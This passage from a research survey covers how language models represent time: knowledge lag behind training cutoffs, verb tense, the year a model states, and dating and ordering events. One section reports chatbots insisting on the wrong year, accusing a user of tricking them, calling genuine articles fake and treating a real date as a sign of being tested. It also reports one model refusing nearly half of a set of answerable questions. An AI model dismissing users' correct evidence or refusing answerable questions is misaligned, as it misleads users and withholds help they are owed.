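Their benchmark, KairosQA, comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts that often records when each became true. From 17 million entries, they kept those whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets. They then kept only the 20% of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, so that the models would at least have read about them. This left 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, and adding a year to a pair makes a question. Most pairs concern sports teams, awards, head coaches and public offices.

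They posed each question in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four answers, adjusted for length. Most of the wrong options were correct for nearby years, so a model couldn't succeed by knowing only that a person was connected to the Hornets. In the free-text version, the model wrote its own answer, and they scored its overlap with the correct one.

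Both models have 6 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of filtered web text in 24 European languages. Fabre and colleagues trained the chronological model on the crawls in order from 2018 to 2025, using about 315 billion tokens from each year. After each year's text, they copied the model and trained the copy briefly at a falling learning rate, which is the usual way to finish a model. This gave them eight models, one with training text ending in each year.

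The shuffled model was most accurate about 2015 and 2020 and fell nearly to chance for 2024, even though its corpus included crawls from that year. Its accuracy by year was almost the same when training stopped earlier, so more training on the same mixture didn't improve its knowledge of recent years. This fits the argument that more training on conflicting text only brings a model closer to the proportions in the text.

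Each chronological model did best on the year just before its endpoint. The final one chose correctly for 38.6% of the 2024 questions and 38.3% of the 2025 questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. These scores are low, but the options were hard to tell apart. The model scored lower on 2018 (34.1%) and 2020 (32.4%), which Fabre and colleagues describe as a relative forgetting of older knowledge. In the free-text version the forgetting was milder, but the model still did best on recent years. Training in chronological order hardly affected general ability. On a standard collection of language and knowledge tests, the shuffled model led for about half of the training, but the two were level by the end.

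The exposure sum has a single peak when writing grows steadily, so it doesn't explain the shuffled model's two peaks. The mix of questions may explain them. KairosQA has 4,718 usable questions for 2014 and 6,628 for 2020, and between those years the share about awards fell from 27% to 20%, while the share about head coaches rose from 7% to 14%. If some kinds of question are easier for models than others, this change would put bumps in the curve. The steep fall toward 2024 is a safer finding, because the mix changed little between 2020 and 2024.

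Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the two models weren't trained on the same text. They had trained the shuffled model before the project began, on crawls from 2020 to 2024, while the chronological model was also trained on crawls from 2018, 2019 and 2025. They argue that the chronological model gained nothing from the 2018 and 2019 crawls, which are of lower quality. The 2025 crawls are more of a problem, because they contain a lot of text about 2024 and add one more term to the exposure sum for every earlier year. Fabre and colleagues limited the comparison to questions about 2024 and before, but this doesn't remove the chronological model's advantage.

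Two facts make the difference in training text less of a problem. The models with earlier endpoints had read nothing from 2025 but also peaked in the year before their last crawl, so the pattern doesn't depend on the extra year. The shuffled model read more text per crawl year, about 500 billion tokens if its corpus was evenly divided, compared with 315 billion. The order of training therefore seems to move the peak, but the gap between the two final models on 2024 is probably larger than it would have been with identical text. Fabre and colleagues did not train both models on the same snapshots, which would have been a cleaner test.

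Several existing open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, showed the same decline toward recent years as the shuffled model. Larger models in a family scored higher overall, but their curves had the same shape. Training in chronological order gave a model newer knowledge, but mostly about subjects that people write about a lot. On questions about 2024, the final chronological model's free-text score was about 0.40 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the bottom half.

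On a second benchmark, the questions from *Set the Clock*, models scored between 1.5% and 10%, and the differences between them were too small to interpret. The evidence that order matters therefore comes only from KairosQA and from one model of each kind.

Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the lost older knowledge in two ways. In the final phase of training, they mixed new 2025 text with an equal amount of filtered text from 2020. This helped slightly on older facts in the multiple-choice version but lowered scores for 2021 to 2025, and changing the proportions only moved the loss from one period to another. They also averaged the weights of models with different endpoints. A plain average of all eight scored 29.7% for 2018 and 23.7% for 2025, below the final model in both years. Even the weighted average that favored the newest model most scored below that model for every year from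 2018 to 2025.

### Nostalgia and neophilia

Zhu and colleagues named two temporal biases a model might have. A model with nostalgia bias relies too heavily on historical data, so its output reflects an earlier state of the world. A model with neophilia bias overemphasizes new information at the expense of established information.

To measure nostalgia and neophilia, they used questions from forecasting sites, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a certain day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed up to 20 months before its release with its accuracy on those that closed 20 to 40, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 months before. Significantly higher accuracy on an earlier period counted as nostalgia and significantly lower accuracy as neophilia.

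Nostalgia was the most common result among the 30 models, and it was usually stronger for more distant periods. Neophilia was rare, and no more common than chance would explain, since 90 comparisons at the 5% level would produce four or five false positives in each direction. One model, Mistral-7B, showed neophilia for the nearest period and nostalgia for the two earlier ones, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to random fluctuation.

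The researchers had expected models to overfit current events, but concluded that models' understanding of world events dates from around 2015, the earliest period the test questions covered, or possibly earlier. The Wikipedia test, by contrast, gave effective cutoffs of about 2020. The researchers suggested that a model can remember an event without understanding it well.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Zhu and colleagues treated a model's release date as its cutoff, which *LLMLagBench* criticizes because release is only the latest date at which training could have ended. A model whose training data ends a year before its release lacks the information to answer many of the "present" questions, so it would seem to favor the past even if it had no bias toward it. An early cutoff can't fully explain the result, since it would give all three earlier periods about the same advantage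 over the present, whereas the advantage tended to grow with distance. But the older questions may also have been easier, or have had fewer possible answers. The experiment shows that accuracy falls as questions get closer to a model's release date, but it doesn't show that models favor 2015.

A different kind of test seems to point the other way. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rank 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the models rank them again. The passage that had ranked last got the date January 1, 2025, and each place above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage.

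With the dates added, the ten highest passages became newer on average for every model. The shift ranged from 0.8 years for the least affected model on one set of queries to 4.78 years for the smaller Llama 3 model on the other. One passage moved 95 places in the ranking. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked four models to pick one from each pair. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The smaller Llama 3 model changed its choice in 25% of cases and the larger Qwen2.5 model in 9%. Larger models were generally less affected.

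These figures probably overstate the preference for new dates. The experiment gave the oldest dates to the passages that had ranked highest without dates, so any reordering, even a random one, would bring newer dates into the top ten and push older ones toward the bottom. The pairs have the same problem, because the experiment could record only switches to the newer passage. Fang and colleagues compared rankings with and without dates. A third run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much of the movement came merely from adding text.

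Even if the preference is real, it doesn't contradict the lag in what models know. The Waseda experiment measures how a model responds to a date in its input, while the Wikipedia and KairosQA tests measure what it learned in training. A model could learn from the web that newer pages are usually better and still have been trained on far more text about 2019 than about 2023. Fang and colleagues leave open whether the preference comes from pretraining data.

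### Newer models

*LLMLagBench* tested models released up to August 2025 on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Its developers chose the questions by hand from some 8,400 candidates, keeping those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates at which the average score drops abruptly.

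For many models, the algorithm found a drop in score well before the declared cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a declared cutoff of July 2024, scored 0.72 on average until September 2023 and 0.19 after that. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The paper suggests that such partial cutoffs might correspond to separate phases of training.

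The dates of the drops make that explanation doubtful as a general account. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot, had their first drop in the same eight days of February 2023, although their declared cutoffs run from October 2023 to July 2025. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training at the same time. A change in the questions around that time, for example toward more obscure events, would produce a shared date, and so would a fall in the amount of news reaching web crawls. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl stopped collecting the *New York Times* and removed its articles from recent snapshots, and other publishers may have left Common Crawl too.

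Not every model declined early. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 from 2021 until November 2024, the cutoff xAI declares, and only then fell. The lag is therefore not inevitable, though a score so close to the maximum leaves little room for a peak to show. xAI hasn't published its training data, so there is no way to tell whether the difference comes from newer text, repetition of recent text or a larger model. Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of the questions in its middle period, and fine-tuning may have taught it to do so even where it had the information.

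A low score on recent facts also doesn't prove that a model lacks them, as the undated questions about Vietnam's merged provinces showed. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models tend to answer with the old map because so much older text describes it and because effective cutoffs are earlier than reported ones, but they did not measure the training data. If they are right, a few documents about a recent change can teach a model the new fact without making it the default answer.

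## What year a model takes the present to be

A model can answer questions about football coaches as if it were 2019 and still write about 2019 in the past tense. Its knowledge of recent facts depends on how much of its training text covers them. Its sense of the present is its ability to place years correctly, so that "In 2021 there" continues with "was" and "In 2035 there" with "will". Stating the current year when asked is a separate ability. A model has no clock, so it must get the year from its training or from text supplied with the question.

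Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University designed one task for a model's sense of the present and another for the year it states. They also checked whether the model's factual answers imply a consistent year.

### The present in verb tenses

The associative task gives a model the words "In 1960 there", with any year in place of 1960, and records the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" together count as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events ("In 2025 there is an election"). These five words received more than 90% of the probability, on average, in each of the 13 base models in the study. The associative current year is the first year y for which

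p(past | y) < p(present or future | y).

If a model gave the past tense 80% for 2021, 55% for 2022 and 30% for 2023, its associative current year would be 2023.

Across the 13 models, the associative current year was 0.85 years away from the training cutoff on average. The Wikipedia perplexity test, which estimates the effective cutoff rather than the end of the data, was off by 2.71 years. Four models matched their cutoff year exactly, eight were one or two years early, and one was a year late. Some of the error comes from working in whole years. The original OLMo, whose training data ends in February or March 2023, is counted as a year off because its associative year is 2022. When the researchers added a month to the prompt, the model's tense changed at January 2023. Adding the month lowered the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, mainly because OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters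 then gave January 2029.

The result held for six other sentence patterns in which the year comes before the verb. The researchers also scored whole sentences with the verb first, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and its "is" version. In both tenses, the sentence's probability rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply. The drop marks the same boundary, but it reflects how familiar each year is to the model as much as it reflects tense.

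To see where the associative year comes from, van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses in samples of OLMo 2's training data. A strict count included only exact phrases such as "In 2019 there was", while a looser count included any sentence with both "in 2019" and one of the five verbs. In the large general web corpus, the strict count changed from past to present or future tense at 2020 and the looser count at 2017. After training on that corpus, the two OLMo 2 models changed tense at 2021 and 2022. In the smaller curated corpus, the counts changed at 2024 and 2023, and training on it moved the models' associative years to 2023 and 2024. The associative year stayed nearly constant within each stage and persisted through later fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the corpus sets the associative year than a comparison of different models would be, because the same models changed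 when their training text did, although the two corpora differ in more than their dates.

### Why tense and facts give different years

OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters switches out of the past tense at 2024 but predicts the September 2018 version of Wikipedia best. Both results can come from the same training text, because the tense a model uses for a year depends on how much of the text about that year is in each tense. People writing after a year describe it in the past tense, while people writing during or before it mostly use the present or future. If the corpus has ten times as much text about 2015 as about 2023, the difference cancels out because it affects all tenses equally.

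In the invented corpus from the previous section, writing grows by 25% a year. Suppose that text about a year uses the present tense if it was written during that year and the past tense if it was written later. The cutoff year then has 30 units of text in the present tense and none in the past. The year before has 24 in the present and 15 in the past, and the year before that has 19.2 and 22. The earliest year described mostly in the present tense is therefore one year before the cutoff, while the total amount of text peaks two years before it. With growth of 10% or none, the earliest such year is two years before the cutoff, while the total is still rising four years back from it. Later text about a year outweighs the text written during it within a few years, so the change in tense stays close to the cutoff.

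Repeated pages can make the tense change earlier. If each yearly snapshot contained every older page again and nobody removed the copies, the tense in this example would change three years before the cutoff. Repetition may be why the models trained on RedPajama and on Falcon's web corpus were both two years early. The example also leaves out that reporters often use the past tense about earlier months of the same year, which moves the change closer to the cutoff.

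A question about the most recent holder of a title doesn't specify a year, so a model's answer depends on what most of its training text says. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 18 such questions, each in three versions, on topics such as Olympic hosts, Nobel laureates and heads of government. They counted an answer as current if it had been correct on even one day of 2023, the year of the OLMo 2 models' cutoff. The base models gave a current answer only 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time and an invented one the remaining 15%. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the questions, gave the current answer to 25% and invented far fewer answers.

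The tense a model attaches to a year also doesn't carry over to events. The researchers tried 29 prompts that named an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. All four OLMo 2 models tested favored the past tense throughout, even for events after the cutoff. "During the" usually introduces a story about the past, so the wording may have outweighed any information the models had about the dates.

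### Where a model keeps past and future apart

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched the activations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for a single direction that distinguishes past years from future ones. They call the result a one-dimensional subspace because a token's position along one direction is a single number.

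A number can correlate with tense without the model using it, so the researchers swapped the number between prompts. For example, the model continues "In 1960, there" in the past tense and "In 2040, there" in the future tense. The researchers ran both prompts, copied the position along the chosen direction from the 2040 run into the 1960 run, and left everything else unchanged. If that position determines the tense, the model should then continue "In 1960, there" with "will". They used a learning procedure to search for the direction that made such swaps work on about 20,000 pairs of prompts, with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 other pairs.

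The search found a direction that worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which both years called for the same tense and nothing needed to change. The same search in a model with random weights scored zero. Copying from prompts such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed, but copying from sums that contained a number like 1945 succeeded more than 90% of the time in several early layers and less often in later ones. The early layers therefore seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year, and only later layers take account of whether it is one.

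When the researchers switched off parts of the network, the effect was largest at the year's tokens in early layers and at the final word of the prompt in late layers. The swaps show that this number controls the verb in one kind of sentence. The experiment doesn't test whether the model also uses it to reason about, say, whether a contract has expired.

### The year a model states

For the declarative task, the researchers gave base models ten fragments to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and gave fine-tuned models ten matching instructions asking for the year. The declarative current year is the average of the answers, rounded to a whole year.

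Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 had no stable answer to what year it was. At the end of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the 7-billion-parameter model's averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. Both models gave their answers a probability of only about 6%. The answers did not match the 2023 cutoff, and they did not consistently match the year mentioned most in the pretraining text, which is 2008 or 2010 depending on the corpus. Some of the scatter probably comes from the prompts. One of them is "Write a story. Story: The year is", and a story can take place in any year.

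After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered every prompt with 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data, with a probability of 50 to 60%. To find out whether fine-tuning had taught the models the year or only how to answer questions, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data. They first removed every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model answered 2021 to every prompt, but with a probability of only 19%. When they instead added a constant to every year in the data, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount, even when the constant was 200. Learning to follow instructions thus makes the answer consistent, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely determine which year the model gives.

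A model that gives its cutoff year as the present year can be wrong. OLMo 2 came out in 2024, so "2023" was already wrong on the day of its release. If a model's training text ends in December 2025 and people use it from June 2026 to June 2027, the cutoff year is wrong in every conversation. A model that has to guess would do better to name a year later than any that is well covered in its training text.

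### Attempts to change the year

If the model used a single record of the present for both tasks, changing its result on one should change its result on the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to make the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 treat a chosen year as the present. They stated the year in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's messages), fine-tuned the model on data with shifted years, and edited its weights directly, changing a small part of the network to alter a particular association. The table gives their results for eight target years. The prompted model had been fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt, and the weight edit shown is the one aimed at verb tense.

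| Target year | Prompt: stated year | Prompt: year from tense | Shifted data: stated year | Shifted data: year from tense | Tense edit: stated year | Tense edit: year from tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 1988 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
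| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | 2041 | 2040 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2058 | 2050 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2223 | 2022 | 2022 | 2223 |

The researchers also tested the prompt on every target year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases. The associative year matched in 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A model without that fine-tuning stated the right year about half the time and did no better on tense.

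Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the stated year to within a year of every target, but the associative year reached its target in only one of eight models, the one aimed at 2029. The model aimed at 2017 changed tense at 2020, but this isn't a partial success, because the models aimed at 1988, 2005 and 2008 did too. Shifting forward worked somewhat better, and the models aimed at 2041 and 2058 came within one and eight years of their targets. Editing the tense association moved the associative year to within six years of all eight targets and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year moved the stated year but not the associative year.

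Prompting often fails in larger models too. Across nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters stated every target year correctly, but its verb tense matched that year only 0.6% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter version did best, at 53.3%, so a prompt can sometimes move the associative year in a larger model.

Developers commonly put the day's date in a system prompt that users can't see, which is how OpenAI's GPT-5.1 can state it. The date can also affect a model's accuracy on unrelated questions. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on standard tests whose questions didn't depend on the date, setting the prompt date to each day of 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and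 up to 14 on arithmetic word problems. Two ordinary days differ much less. Accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year, and no date helped different models or tests in the same way. For the one model they checked, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation as changing the date, so in these tests the date acted as an arbitrary change to the prompt. They recommend that evaluators either remove the date or keep it constant and report it.

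### Chat models that disputed the date

Soon after chatbots reached the public, users noticed that they could be inconsistent about the year. In February 2023 someone asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing. According to Fortune (2023), it replied that the film had not been released yet: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then said it was very confident that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the chatbot gave the correct date when asked directly. Like the models in the Stanford study, it could state the right year and still write as if it were another, though Microsoft's system was built differently and the cause may have been different too.

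In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user fixing a script reports that the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and said the computer's clock was wrong. When told that it was April 3, 2025, the model answered that its "internal system clock" showed the same day in 2024. Its reasoning listed a typing error, a test and a wrongly set computer as possible explanations for the user's statement. Other users described the same behavior, and one pointed out that it could send people looking for a clock fault that didn't exist. Several replies said Google's products behaved differently because the consumer app could look up the date, while the developer site gave the model no tools unless the user turned them on.

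In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it did not accept that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account, in which the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He showed it news articles, encyclopedia entries and image search results from 2025, and it called them fakes and pointed to details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy later found that he had left the search tool off, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

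A model can doubt the current date even when it has search results and the correct date in its prompt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post from February, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro produced before its answers. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but in its reasoning it had treated search results from 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it took the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that it was in a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main effect was that it used more time and tokens.

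A chatbot can also deny a recent event without being confused about the year. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that the capture had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) found that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, because it then searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the journalists blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

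The uneven spread of training text may explain the Gemini cases. In a corpus that ends in 2024, almost every page that mentions events of 2026 is a forecast, a plan, fiction or a mistake. A model lowers its loss by learning that association, and it may then treat a real news report from 2026 as one of these. The Stanford results fit this explanation, since a prompt rarely changed which years the models wrote about as future, but those experiments used short sentences and open models rather than conversations with Gemini. Google hasn't published the training data needed to check this. Developers of an open model could test the explanation by adding invented news reports with later dates to the training text and seeing whether the model still treats real ones as fiction.

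## Dating events, and knowing when a date is uncertain

Verb tense reveals little about how well a model can date events. A model can write about 2019 in the past tense and still not reliably distinguish whether a particular event happened in 2016 or 2018. The OLMo 2 models used the past tense even for named events that were still to come. Asking for the year of an event is a more direct test, and a wrong answer also shows how far off the model was and in which direction.

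### Bias, spread and order

The signed dating error of an answer is the year the model gives minus the true year:

e = ŷ − y.

The error is positive when the model dates an event too late and negative when it dates the event too early. Bias is the average error over a set of events, and spread is the standard deviation of those errors. Order error is the share of event pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

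A model can date events badly and still have no overall bias. Suppose three events happened in 1850, 1900 and 1950, and a model dates them to 1950, 1900 and 1850. Its errors are +100, 0 and −100 years, so its bias is zero, but the spread is 82 years and all three pairs are in the wrong order. A model that answered 1900 every time would also have no overall bias, with errors of +50, 0 and −50 years. Calculating bias separately for each period would show that it dates the oldest event 50 years too late and the newest 50 years too early.

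### What the skew predicts for old events

The uneven supply of text over time could affect how a model dates events in at least three ways. When unsure, the model might lean toward the years its corpus covers best, dating old events too late and very recent ones too early. It might instead lean toward the present, dating nearly everything too late, especially the oldest events. Or thin coverage might only make its memory vaguer, so that its guesses would spread more widely for older events but their average error would stay near zero.

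For events before about 2000, a bias toward well-covered years and a bias toward the present produce similar dating errors, because the well-covered years are recent. The errors differ only for events between the best-covered years and the training cutoff, where the first bias makes dates too early and the second makes them too late. Even there the test is weak, because a model seldom gives a year later than its assumed present, so its errors about recent events will mostly be too early under either bias. Comparing models whose corpora peak in different years would separate the two biases better.

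A lean can also be a sensible response to doubt. Suppose a model has weak evidence that an event happened in year x, and the years it considers likely in general center on m. Under simple assumptions (both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve), the guess with the smallest expected squared error is

ŷ = w x + (1 − w) m,

where w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the evidence. If x is 1850, m is 2000 and w is 0.9, the best guess is 1865, which is 15 years later than the evidence suggests. For a famous event w is close to 1 and the lean vanishes, so a test that uses only famous events could miss it.

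### Tests that ask for a date

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how well models date events in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They collected events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 1750 to 2023, dropped descriptions that mention a year, and asked six models to date 3,000 of them. GPT-4 gave the exact year for 77% of the events, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for 53%. Exact days were much harder. GPT-4 got 56% right and Llama 3.1 got 13%.

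Most of Llama 3.1's wrong years were fairly close, but its worst was more than 300 years off. Because the events span only 273 years, that guess must have fallen outside the tested period. Wallat and colleagues also report that the model's dates were too recent for many questions. This suggests that the errors don't come only from vague knowledge of dates, and it fits a bias toward either the well-covered years or the present. They don't report the average bias or separate the errors by period, so their results can't show whether the bias grows with an event's age.

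Newer models do better on events of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on 2,148 of 2,344 events taken from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The model gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event for 1,744 of those tested, or 81%.

They also measured how well Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters predicted each event's description and year, using the loss per byte of text. The average loss was nearly the same for every decade from 1700 on and only slightly lower for recent ones, so events famous enough for a Wikipedia timeline seem about as familiar to the model whether they happened in 1750 or 1990. But the year makes up only a few characters of the scored text, so uncertainty about the date would barely change the loss.

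A language model may be able to explain an event without being able to date it. Luo and colleagues tested several time-bounded models on the 1,744 events that Gemini had dated correctly, scoring answers both with and without requiring the correct year. The fine-tuned version of talkie could explain 53.3% of the events from before its 1930 cutoff, but could both explain and correctly date 34.5%. It therefore gave the wrong year or no year for about a third of the events it could explain.

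Signed errors are also available for a related task, writing in the style of a given year. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions as a particular kind of writer from between 1831 and 1930 would have, such as an Indian historian in 1922. They trained a classifier on dated texts to estimate when each answer seemed to have been written, then subtracted the year they had asked for. On average, answers seemed to have been written 105 years too late for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 79 for GPT-4o and 28 for GPT-4.1. Newer models had average errors close to zero, at −2 years for GPT-5.4 and +4 for GPT-6 Astra.

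Most of the models in that test were trained on far more modern prose than Victorian prose, so a lean toward the present is expected. The result for talkie is more informative because its corpus has no modern text. Its fine-tuned version still wrote in a style 13 years too late on average, and its base version 30 years. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the corpus probably contains more text from later decades, since publishers were releasing more and more books. That would be a lean toward well-covered years, although in talkie's corpus those are also the years nearest its cutoff. The test measures style, so a model could do badly on it and still date every battle of the Crimean War correctly.

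### Putting events in order

A model that dates events well should be able to identify which of two came first, but models often can't. When Wallat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to order pairs of events, it was right 54% of the time for events from the same year, 70% for events ten years apart and 87% for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 scored about 50% at every distance, which is no better than guessing.

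Missing dates can't explain Llama 3.1's failure. If it knows the exact year of 53% of events, it knows both years in about 28% of pairs, and it would score about 64% if it guessed at random on the rest. It apparently didn't use the dates it knew when it compared two events. The results for some other models look unreliable, since three of them have exactly the same score at gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years, which suggests a fault in the data or the scoring.

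*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could sort events whose dates it already knew. The researchers asked it for the year of each event in a large set from the twentieth century, kept only the events it dated exactly, and chose one for each year. They then gave it shuffled lists of these events to put in order. It sorted every pair correctly, but got the whole order right for only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the longer lists.

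This measure is strict because a single swap makes the whole list count as wrong. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. Their τ values imply that GPT-4.1 reversed 6 to 7% of pairs in lists of 5 to 20 events and 17% in lists of 100. It usually got the broad sequence right but not the details. GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered lists of every length without a mistake. Reasoning before answering presumably lets a model write down each date and then sort the dates. Order errors are therefore better evidence of how a model uses its dates than of whether the corpus supplied them.

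### Compressed distances between years

*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were, from 0 to 1. Each model gave a million ratings to cover every pair. Larger models rated recent years as clearly different from one another but treated years in the distant past or future as much alike. This is the experiment most often taken to show that models have a distorted sense of the past, but it didn't ask them for any dates.

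Li and colleagues compare this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, by which people notice differences in proportion to the size of what they are judging. Their formula measures each year from a reference year R. For two years on the same side of R, the distance is

d(i, j) = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |.

The measure takes the logarithm of each year's distance from a reference year R. It subtracts one logarithm from the other when both years are on the same side of R, and adds them when the years are on opposite sides. With R set at 2025, the years 2005 and 2015 are ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.69 apart, whereas 1815 and 1825 are ln 210 − ln 200 = 0.05 apart, so the more recent ten-year gap is about 14 times as large.

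The reference formula fitted the ratings better than two alternatives for six of the 12 models. One alternative used the plain logarithm of each year as a number, and the other counted how many digits differ. For GPT-4o, the reference formula accounted for 54% of the variation in ratings, against 45% for the plain logarithm. The plain logarithm did better for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none of the formulas accounted for any of the variation for the two smallest Llama models.

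The fit doesn't show that the models treat 2025 as the present, because the researchers chose that reference year, R, themselves. They argue that estimating R from the data would mix up a model's sense of time with its handling of numbers. Many other reference years could also give a good fit, because the tested years span ten centuries and most are far from 2025. For example, moving R from 2025 to 2010 only changes the distance to 1600 from 425 years to 410.

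Li and colleagues also estimated the reference year without the formula, by moving a five-year window along the timeline to find where a model rated neighboring years as least alike. Five models had a fairly clear point: 2010 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, 2020 for the 72-billion version and 2024 for GPT-4o. These may not be estimates of the present, because years with a lot of distinctive text should also be the easiest to tell apart. The first three are close to the years that OLMo 2's pretraining text mentions most, 2008 and 2010. Li and colleagues found similar compression in three embedding models, especially among future years, and attribute it to the small amount of training text about specific future years.

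A model can reasonably judge 1815 and 1825 to be alike and still know that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, so compressed similarity doesn't imply misdating. If a model did retrieve dates from a compressed scale, with the same amount of random error everywhere on it, the spread of its dates would grow with distance from the reference year. An error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale would put an event from 2005 between about 2003 and 2007, and an event from 1825 between about 1804 and 1844. This error wouldn't pull dates toward the present. If anything, the average date would be slightly early, because an equal error on the logarithmic scale covers more years on the earlier side. Llama 3.1 dated events too late on average in the dating test, so compression alone doesn't explain its dates.

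### Accuracy by period

Other tests ask for a fact about a named year, so they show which periods a model knows about. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) used about 27,000 questions drawn from *New York Times* articles published from 1987 to 2007, and accuracy rose slightly toward the later years. On a second set of questions, such as which team a player was on, accuracy peaked between 2015 and 2017 and then fell until 2020, where the questions end. One of the models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had training text up to June 2021, so the peak came several years before its cutoff, as it does in newer models.

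The same researchers found that models often ignored the year in a question. For 62.5% of the subjects in the second set, text-davinci-003 gave the same answer whatever the year. RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model gave Real Madrid as Cristiano Ronaldo's club for every year. A model that hasn't linked a fact to a period can't date it. Both text-davinci-003 and the much smaller Alpaca did much worse on questions beginning with "when" than on those beginning with "who" or "where".

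Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ChroKnowledge*, asked 11 models for Wikidata facts as of each year from 2010 to 2023. The models were most accurate about the middle years, and their accuracy fell for the last years. When they only had to choose among four answers or judge a statement true or false, their scores rose with later years. Models can evidently recognize some recent facts that they can't produce unprompted, as with Vietnam's merged provinces.

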